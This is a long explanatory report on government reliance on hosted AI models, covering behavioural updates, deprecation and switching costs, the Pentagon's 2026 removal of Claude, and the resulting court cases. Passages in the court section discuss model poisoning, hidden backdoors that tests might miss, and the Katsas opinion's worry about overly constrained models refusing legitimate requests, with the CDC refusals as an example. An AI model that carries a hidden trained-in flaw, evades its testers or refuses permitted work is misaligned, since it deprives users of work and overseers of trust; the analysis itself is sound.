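# Government Dependence on a Single AI Model and the Duties Around Changes to It

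## How hosted models change and how agencies come to depend on them

A government agency comes to depend on a single AI model when it builds its daily work around a model that a private company, the provider, runs and controls. The provider can retrain or retire the model, or end the agency's access, and the agency then has to adapt or do without. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches. Six months later the President ordered every federal agency to stop using it, and some cut access the same day. Such episodes raise the question of what a provider owes an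 agency before changing a model, and what a government owes the provider in return.

Most of the models discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Their makers generally keep them on servers and charge for each request. The running example is an invented benefits office whose 200 caseworkers decide claims for housing assistance. They use a hosted model to summarize claim files, copy facts from the files into a fixed electronic form, and draft letters to claimants.

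### What a hosted model consists of

When a caseworker asks for a summary, the request goes to someone else's machines and passes through several pieces of software before an answer comes back. The name on the customer's invoice refers to the whole bundle. At its center are the weights, billions of numbers set by training that turn incoming text into a prediction of what should follow. A system prompt puts standing instructions in front of each request. Safety filters, often called classifiers, screen requests and answers and can block either. A router decides which machine handles the request, and the serving software runs the weights on the hardware and picks each next word from the probabilities they produce. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) also include systems that fetch documents for the model to read, and they stress that the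 service assembles this whole configuration at the moment of the request.

The provider can technically change any of this without action by the customer, and it promises to keep only part of it fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model ID stay the same for the life of that ID, while the router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks words can change, occasionally with small visible effects. Version pinning, which means calling a release by its exact identifier, therefore fixes only the weights. An alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer version, does not fix even those. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) document in *Silent Updates* that the Chinese provider DeepSeek kept one alias in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases. They also observe that governance rules mostly concern the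 weights, although many of the changes happen in the prompts, filters and routing around them.

The office does control one layer, the instructions its staff wrote, but they developed those through trial and error, by testing them with the rest of the bundle.

### Four kinds of change

A behavioral update is any change by the provider that alters how a model responds, whether or not the model's name changes. Suppose the provider tightens a safety filter over a weekend without notifying the office that uses the model. On Monday the model refuses to summarize claim files that describe domestic violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered similar refusals in 2025, but the cause was a mismatch rather than an update. The agency was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government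 to fix the problem.

Deprecation is only an announcement that a model version will be retired. An office might learn in March that its version will be retired in May, but until then the model keeps working as before. After retirement, every request returns an error. The office would probably notice, but it might not. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 5,139 code changes in open-source projects that matched official deprecations and found some programs that had suppressed the error and kept running, including one built to identify breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

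Withdrawal ends one customer's access while the model remains available to others. For example, a benefits office might lose access after a dispute with the provider over the terms of use, while a tax office using the same model keeps it. Someone above the agency can also order the withdrawal. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the President's order, and Anthropic had no say in the decision.

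Companies use different terms for the stages of retiring a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls retirement "shutdown." According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "legacy" model no longer gets updates and might be deprecated at some point. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses "legacy" for the notice period, when the end date is already set. A contract that promised the benefits office notice of "legacy status" would therefore give it quite different warnings from Anthropic and AWS.

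### Three routes of supply

An agency that buys directly from the provider deals with a single company, which can change every layer. The agency should also be the first customer to hear about changes. Anthropic posts retirements on its website and emails customers with active deployments, giving at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The email goes to the account holder, and Kim points out that this fails when the account belongs to a contractor. Several projects in the study learned of a retirement only from an error message.

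When an agency uses a model through a cloud company, the model provider makes the weights, but the cloud company controls much of what surrounds them. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs Bedrock's models in accounts that the model providers cannot enter. The cloud company may also add its own filters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so a model with the same name can behave differently on the two services. The cloud company may also set its own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later.

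On this route, the cloud company tends to hear about changes first. AWS commits to notifying its customers when a provider moves a model to legacy status, with six months' notice for most models and 45 days for others, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Anthropic tells customers on any cloud platform, even one it operates itself, to look up the dates rather than rely on an email. On some types of Azure deployment, the office would not have to do anything, because Microsoft upgrades a retiring version automatically. In Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies, the replacement becomes available for testing about 30 days before the old version stops. This is convenient, but it means that a model the office has had about a month to test may start summarizing its claims.

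The longest chain runs through an integrator, a contractor that builds a provider's model into a product it sells to the agency. The provider can change the weights, a cloud company can change the serving software, and the integrator can change the prompts, the tools and even the choice of model. The agency is usually the last to learn of these changes. *LLM model lifecycle*, from the automation software company UiPath, warns that UiPath's support dates for a model may differ from those of the model's maker. *Model deprecation*, from the large defense software contractor Palantir, describes a tool that flags the affected parts of a customer's system, but the customer must still work out how each part uses the old model and select a new one. An agency may not even know which models it uses. After the President's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand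 dependencies and identify potential alternatives", and an internal State Department message about Anthropic said to "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor.

An isolated classified network alters all three routes because the provider has no connection to the copy it supplied. In the lawsuit over the 2026 measures, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it hands over the model, either to the department or to its main contractor. The deployed copy is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A newer Claude must completely replace the old one, and both the cloud companies and the department test it before anyone uses it for real work.

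So the provider's weekend change cannot happen there, and a public retirement date does not by itself switch the copy off. Whoever runs the network can presumably still change the prompts and filters, and the provider can still decline to supply the next version. (These facts concern how one company's model reaches one department. The legal fight around them is a separate matter, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the government in a parallel case, as Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, record.)

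### What switching costs

Installing a different model is a small part of the switching cost, which is everything an agency must spend or lose to replace one model with another. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, on the Pentagon's removal of the model in 2026, a source close to Palantir calls the swap itself simple. Most of the switching cost comes from retesting, rewriting prompts and tools, security approval, staff retraining, and worse performance during the move.

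Retesting comes first because nobody can tell in advance what will break. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming tasks to seven Claude models, several times each. Code for databases and logins held up across versions, but output in a fixed data format did worse. One model wrapped its answers in extra description, and three returned an empty record where an older model had filled one in. This was a small trial, done by hand through a chat window, but the benefits office feeds this kind of fixed-format output into its electronic form. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, the developers had to check speed in each region and running cost as well as accuracy, and they report going through such a forced migration roughly every twelve months.

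How much code an agency must rewrite after a model change depends on what it has built. Kim found a median of 6 added lines for applications that only send prompts, 63 where the model calls other tools, 155 where it draws on a store of documents, and 693 where developers had trained the old model further on their own data. These counts probably understate the labor, since working out what to change can take longer than writing the new code. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at the software company Tursio took a couple of months, and that a standing set of tests and a written guide later cut this to a couple of weeks.

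Companies and open-source projects can put a new model into service the day it works, but an agency needs security approval first. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that in the Pentagon even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months." A provider new to classified work also needs a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting.

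Staff who use a model every day learn which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look, but that knowledge does not carry over to a new model. For a while after the change, they check for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Kahn expects the risk of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, to be slightly higher during this period.

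For the benefits office, the bill might look like this. Every figure is illustrative, and an hour of anyone's time costs $60.

| Part of the switching cost | Illustrative assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting | 1,000 old claims, graded twice, 30 minutes each time | $60,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and tools | 2 engineers for 8 weeks | $38,400 |
| Security approval | 500 staff hours and a $50,000 outside assessment | $80,000 |
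| Staff retraining | 6 hours for each of 200 caseworkers | $72,000 |
| Worse performance during the move | 30 minutes lost per caseworker per day for 40 working days | $240,000 |
| Total | | $490,400 |

The rewriting that a software engineer would think of first makes up about 8 percent of the total. Nearly half comes from the half hour a day that caseworkers lose, which is also the least certain figure in the table. If they lost only 15 minutes a day, the total would fall by $120,000, more than three times the cost of the rewriting. The breakdown would be very different for an office with a dozen staff and a great deal of custom code. In either case, a bill of this size gives the supplier some bargaining power over the customer, which economists call the hold-up problem.

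The delay may do more harm than the expense. If testing and rewriting take 8 weeks and approval takes another 13, the office needs 21 weeks, but 60 days' notice gives it less than 9. Unless it started before the announcement, it would have to process claims by hand for about 12 weeks. The table leaves out the cost of that work and the harm to any claimant who loses a payment because of a bad summary. Late starts are common. Kim estimates that 82 percent of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date, although the study's coders could identify only 40 percent of those late ones as repairs to something in live use.

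### Why a model is hard to replace like for like

An agency that dislikes the new release of an ordinary program can often keep running the old one for years. Kim notes that an agency using a hosted model cannot do this, because the old version exists only on machines that no longer respond to requests. Ordinary software also comes with some account of what it should do, which a buyer can use to test a substitute, but Chishti and colleagues point out that providers of hosted models define no such behavioral specification. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence, and a new version that scores better on average can still do worse on particular tasks that the old one handled.

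The benefits office wants a successor to handle claims more or less as the old model did, including behavior that nobody wrote down because nobody had to. The closest thing the office has to a specification is the old model's answers, which it can collect only while that model still runs.

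## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, February to October 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had to find such a successor during a war, and for far more people than work in a benefits office. It gave itself six months to stop using Claude and took about seven. Most of what is known about the switch comes from officials with a stake in how it is perceived, or from staff and contractors who spoke anonymously, so the figures should be treated with some caution.

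### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million. Only Anthropic supplied AI for the department's classified networks, and that was still true in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

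National security users had worked with Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic builds for them, since March 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where its models did intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the absence of other developers to how they sold their products. In a podcast interview reported by Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, he said that Anthropic's rivals had pursued large customers less aggressively and had not sent engineers to work inside them in the same way. If he is right, the dependence grew out of ordinary sales and support work, not a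 decision to rely on one model for classified work.

Claude also reached soldiers and analysts through Palantir, the integrator that assembles Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled software platform. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the intelligence agencies and NATO allies use the platform to see many streams of data in one interface. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000 now. The estimate is rough because it relies on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

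Claude was one of many components of Maven, and some of the data comes from separate software that recognizes targets automatically. But Claude was hard to remove. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. One of them said Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. Code that Claude Code wrote should keep running without it, but prompts tuned to Claude's habits would need rewriting, for the same reason that the benefits office would have to rewrite its own.

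### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic's terms of use for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not access the copies of Claude it had supplied. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

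Anthropic gave a separate reason for each limit. It did not believe current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and thought using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. It regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and Amodei argued in emails to Michael that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The company added that, as far as it knew, neither limit had affected any government mission.

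The Pentagon answered that the law already prohibits the uses Anthropic was worried about, and that a supplier should not add its own conditions. It also had a practical objection. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that there was considerable gray area around both categories. He argued that the department could not negotiate individual uses with a company or find that Claude had unexpectedly blocked one. Michael later recalled that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time when it needed an exception. That would work poorly in the middle of an operation. Anthropic's point about missions is a good answer to the charge that the limits were doing harm, but the Pentagon was mostly worried about a case that had not come up yet.

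The worry grew in January, after the raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that access might be at risk. Ma reports that Michael went to Hegseth and asked what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next such raid. Michael described a "whoa moment" in which the Pentagon's leaders saw that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative." Apparently in the same episode, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Nothing had gone wrong in Venezuela, and the leaders recognized their dependence by imagining a failure, though the model was already in use for raids by then.

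On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, which bars a company from certain defense contracts. Hegseth also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. The Pentagon did have contracts with other vendors, but their models were not yet running on the classified networks.

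Anthropic refused on February 26. In the same statement, it promised to "work to enable a smooth transition to another provider" if the department dropped Claude, and to keep its models available for as long as required. Amodei had already made this offer more than once in his emails, and he repeated it after the designation. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) specified that the models would be available at a nominal cost during the transition and that Anthropic's engineers would continue to support them. It is not clear how much of this help the Pentagon took.

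### The order and the moving deadline

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that used it as the Pentagon did would have six months to stop. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time, which it had already offered to do. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic has since challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results.

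Read literally, Hegseth's post barred Palantir from doing business with Anthropic, even though Palantir had to keep Claude running in Maven until August. Krumins and Ligon record that Anthropic pointed out a version of this contradiction in court. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defense contracts.

Civilian agencies moved quickly. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. Many of these agencies seem to have offered Claude to staff as a general assistant, which is easy to switch off. Even so, removing it abruptly could disrupt work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that involved Claude.

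At the Pentagon the deadline moved twice, and one part of the Air Force then set an earlier one.

| Date of the instruction | Who gave it | Claude to be gone by |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth | August 27 |
| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies, in a second memo | September 29 |
| July 9 | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | September 1 |

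Davies's two memos were almost identical, and each allowed 180 days for the removal. The main difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), is that the second no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." The removal covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exceptions. The memo quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) limited them to critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists" and required any unit requesting one to submit a plan for managing the risk. A unit that requests an exception is admitting dependence, so the number of requests would be useful to know, but the Pentagon has not released it.

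Paperwork took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own order, which was less than a page long, on May 21. Its research laboratory sent the notice to contractors on July 9, after 98 days had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that had not were left with 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products and 54 days to remove them. The 54 days were slightly less than the 60 that Anthropic's commercial customers get before a model is retired.

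Uses of Claude were hard to find. Software companies license from and subcontract to one another, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought calls Claude. Breaking Defense notes that even filing an accurate report could be complicated. Some companies acted before they were asked. In early March, an investor told CNBC that ten companies in his fund had stopped using Claude for defense work and were already replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They were startups, though, and he described them as very strict in interpreting the rules.

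### Claude in the war on Iran

The war on Iran began on February 28, the day after the order, and the military kept using Claude in it. A source who knew the model's military uses told CBS News that the military used it mainly to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out patterns and relevant facts faster than an analyst could. According to press accounts, Claude did this work in Maven, where it helped the military identify possible targets.

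Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said it could be ready for the next strike in under four hours, when the analysis used to take days. He was speaking of AI in general, and he stressed that a human was still involved. Outsiders can't tell how much of that pace was due to Claude, since Maven has many other parts. But if the language model had stopped working in the first week of March, people would have had to read those reports themselves.

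On March 17 Cameron Stanley, who heads digital and AI work at the Pentagon, said it would take over a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that work to install a different model had already begun. Stanley's estimate is probably the best single piece of evidence of how dependent the Pentagon was, because he was in charge of its AI work, spoke less than three weeks after the order, and had no obvious reason to make the department look slow.

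The continued use of Claude indicates that the Pentagon had no replacement ready. It had no other model on its classified networks, and it would have had to change tools in the middle of a campaign. One expert told Reuters that the continued use was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude, but that might have been clearer if the Pentagon had kept Claude when a worse model was already approved and installed.

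### How far the switch had got by September

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael gave the next public update on September 10, speaking to reporters at a defense industry conference. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that "about 90%" of the work had moved, that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

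The 90 percent figure is Michael's estimate, and he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. The distinction matters because the last tenth of the systems could easily be the hardest to move. If the figure is right, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work in 195 days, two weeks more than Hegseth had first allowed for all of it.

Michael's statement about Maven is hard to confirm. He gave no exact date for the move, and "months ago" is barely consistent with the testing still going on in June, though Maven may have been moved first. He was also defending the department's handling of the switch.

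The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. According to Michael, some classified work still ran on Anthropic's models on September 10, so use ended between those dates, at most 220 days after the order. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude. But the delay was at most 39 days, counting from August 27.

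Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", and said this would have been a mistake even without a dispute. He gave the example of a model falling behind its competitors and leaving the military with a second-rate tool. In March he had described a different danger, losing access altogether. The concession deserves more weight than the 90 percent figure because it reflects poorly on the department. The Pentagon has since brought in several suppliers.

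### What the switch cost

No official has published the total cost of changing models. The dollar figures in coverage of the dispute, such as the $200 million agreement and the more than $1 billion in potential Maven-related contracts, are contract values and don't measure that cost. There are only descriptions of it, most of them from the first month.

The fullest account is Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story based on interviews with staff, former officials and contractors. One official said that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data, and programmers had lost Claude Code. A contractor said that the department's IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." Staff time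 and retraining also made up most of the benefits office's bill, but nobody has counted the hours lost at the Pentagon.

The forecasts and the outcome differ most on security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, expected certification to take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. The Pentagon finished in about seven. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have put new models into systems that already had approval, which would fit the view of the source close to Palantir who told Scientific American that the swap was simple. The department may also have tested less. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked" but does not describe what the testers checked. This is the most serious gap in the record, because a short approval is good news only if the replacement went through the tests that a longer one would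 have included.

Opinions of the replacements vary by source and date. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The models had changed by then, so both may have been right. But Michael was speaking for users and offered no test results.

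Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, GenAI.mil, rather than the new models. GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email, and it offered no way for other software to call it. The comparison is weak evidence about Maven, which runs on different networks.

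Some of the cost came from doubt about whether the ban would last. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to another supplier and removing Claude in a way they could reverse. Some Pentagon staff delayed replacing it, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. In an ordinary retirement the model does not return, so an agency has no reason to preserve the option of restoring it.

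In other respects the Pentagon was in an easier position than most customers would be. No one could change or shut off its copies of Claude from outside, the provider had offered to help, and the old model stayed available for about seven months. That was long enough to give Claude and its successors the same intelligence reports and compare the answers. Officials have not said whether anyone made that comparison.

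## The court fight over whether a provider could alter or disable a military model

The Pentagon's legal ground for excluding Claude was a finding that Anthropic might alter the model or switch it off while the military was relying on it. Anthropic challenged the finding in two courts on March 9, 2026. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company, and in September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government. The courts applied different statutes and gave weight to different facts about what a provider controls.

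### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the supply chain risk designation on two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, because it feared that the global market in information technology had left the military open to attack. Defense Department instructions from 2012 described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges had little precedent for applying either law. An early analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers before 2026, in September 2025.

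| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Similar acts, and also "manipulating" a product |
| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none before the exclusion | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
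| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

The last row shows why there were two cases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) notes that a supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged everything else in the Northern District of California: the § 3252 designation, the President's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. The government never defended the contractor ban on its merits, and its lawyers conceded that no statute supported it.

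Anthropic's early win in California did not protect its military business because it covered only one of the two designations. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the two public orders, but left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case, and the phase-out continued. According to Krumins and Ligon, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war.

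### The government's argument, step by step

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo. He dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Together with the sworn statements Michael gave later, the memo amounts to an argument with seven steps:

1. The military uses Claude in live operations, so a failure at the wrong moment could cost lives.
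2. Anthropic insists on limits that go beyond the law and will not give them up.
3. Anthropic also wants a say in operations, since its leaders proposed that the department call them for exceptions.
4. It has the means to enforce its limits, because it can "alter system guardrails and model weights" and could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.
5. The department might not notice a change, because a language model is a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.
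6. Anthropic might really do it, given its hostile statements in the press and its questions about the Venezuela raid.
7. Nothing short of exclusion would remove the risk.

Nobody disputed that the military relied on Claude or that Anthropic had refused to drop its limits. On the claim that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond the usage policy itself. The phone call was a way to get an exception to that policy, and offering exceptions suggests that Anthropic did not want a veto.

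There was also little evidence that Anthropic would interfere. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use it had asked about, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to that use. Lin wrote that the government had not found "an articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere or planned to. She also pointed out that the two limits had been in the contract all along, including when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its product.

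Michael's memo treated control over a model as one thing, but a provider might exercise it by accessing the copy already running, shaping the next version, or refusing to supply one. The evidence on each of these is quite different.

### The running copy

In response, Anthropic's chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said in sworn statements that the company could not access the copies on Pentagon systems. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'"

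The government's position then changed. On March 17 Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second sworn statement, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers wrote in later briefs that real-time access to the deployed model "is not DoW's true concern." Lin treated the point as conceded and called the original risk assessment a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, one that Anthropic could have cleared up if asked beforehand.

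A court examined this claim more closely than any other about provider control, but the test was still limited. Lin decided the case on written statements, without a trial. She accepted the statements from Anthropic's own staff because the government offered nothing to contradict them, and no independent engineer examined the systems for her. But the Pentagon runs those networks and said it was auditing them for malicious software in Anthropic's products. It was better placed than anyone to find a back door, and it never told her that it had found one.

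The finding covers models installed on the Pentagon's systems. It does not apply to the benefits office, whose provider runs the model on its own machines and can change a filter or close the account at any time. Michael's first account of the danger was wrong about the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but it would fairly describe how most civilian agencies get their models.

### The next version

Anthropic trains every new Claude, so it has considerable influence over how the next one behaves. After the government gave up its argument about remote access, its case depended on this influence. Its lawyers said the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments. They called this model poisoning, which means deliberately training a hidden flaw into a model.

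Lin answered that cloud companies and the department test each version before anyone uses it, with prompts that imitate real work, and compare the results with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Lin added that the department decides when to install a new version, so worry about future models did not justify haste, and that any supplier could do what the government feared. The government conceded that Claude was not inherently riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

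The government's own conduct makes the poisoning theory harder to believe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. If officials had seriously feared that Anthropic would poison its next model, they would have had reason to avoid Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact about training. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude through the training of each version. He added that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the passage. This is a good reply to Anthropic, because a frozen copy is safe from its maker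 only until someone replaces it, and old models fall behind quickly. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon was installing instead. Anthropic differed because it had announced which uses it objected to.

Neither court took evidence on whether the department's tests would catch a hidden change. Lin found only that the government had offered no reason to think they wouldn't, which is enough to decide a lawsuit but doesn't establish that the tests would work. Testers can only find behavior they think to trigger, and a model trained to fail in one rare situation might pass every other test. The Pentagon had the tests and a strong incentive to explain their weaknesses, so its failure to do so counts against it. Still, this was the part of Michael's argument that most needed an expert witness.

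Katsas also raised a danger that involves no secrecy. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail. This seems a more realistic worry than poisoning, since a model trained to be cautious might refuse a legitimate request without anyone at the company wanting it to. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited the CDC's trouble in 2025 as an example, but that involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The majority accepted the prospect of such failures as a reasonable basis for the Secretary's decision, which is not a finding that Claude had ever failed the military in this way.

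### Refusing to supply a model

A provider can also decline to sell, and nobody in either case denied this. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the President. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business," but objects to a supplier that stays in the business while reserving control over lawful uses.

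If Anthropic had refused to supply the Pentagon, the copies already installed would have kept running. The Pentagon would have had an aging model and time to look for another, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. Lin therefore saw no need for a security designation. The Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers and could have dropped Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

The government replied that ordinary procurement measures would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin gave this little weight, because Michael's memo had not mentioned it and existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred. Still, it was perhaps the government's most practical point, because the department would not have learned which contractors' products used Claude by ending a contract with Anthropic.

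The Defense Production Act is the law most directly aimed at a supplier's refusal, and Hegseth had threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. Lin read the threat as a sign that Hegseth did not believe in the sabotage risk, since it implied that the company was essential to national security. A supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, but it is hard to see why the department would force more of a product into its systems if it feared the maker would corrupt it.

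### The California ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that § 3252 targets covert acts by an adversary, and that a company arguing openly about contract terms does not fit the definition. She reasoned that if stubbornness were enough, the law would not limit the Secretary at all.

The department had also skipped steps that the law requires. The Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but they did not discuss any less intrusive alternatives. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with the company, provided the assessment instead. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei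 about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

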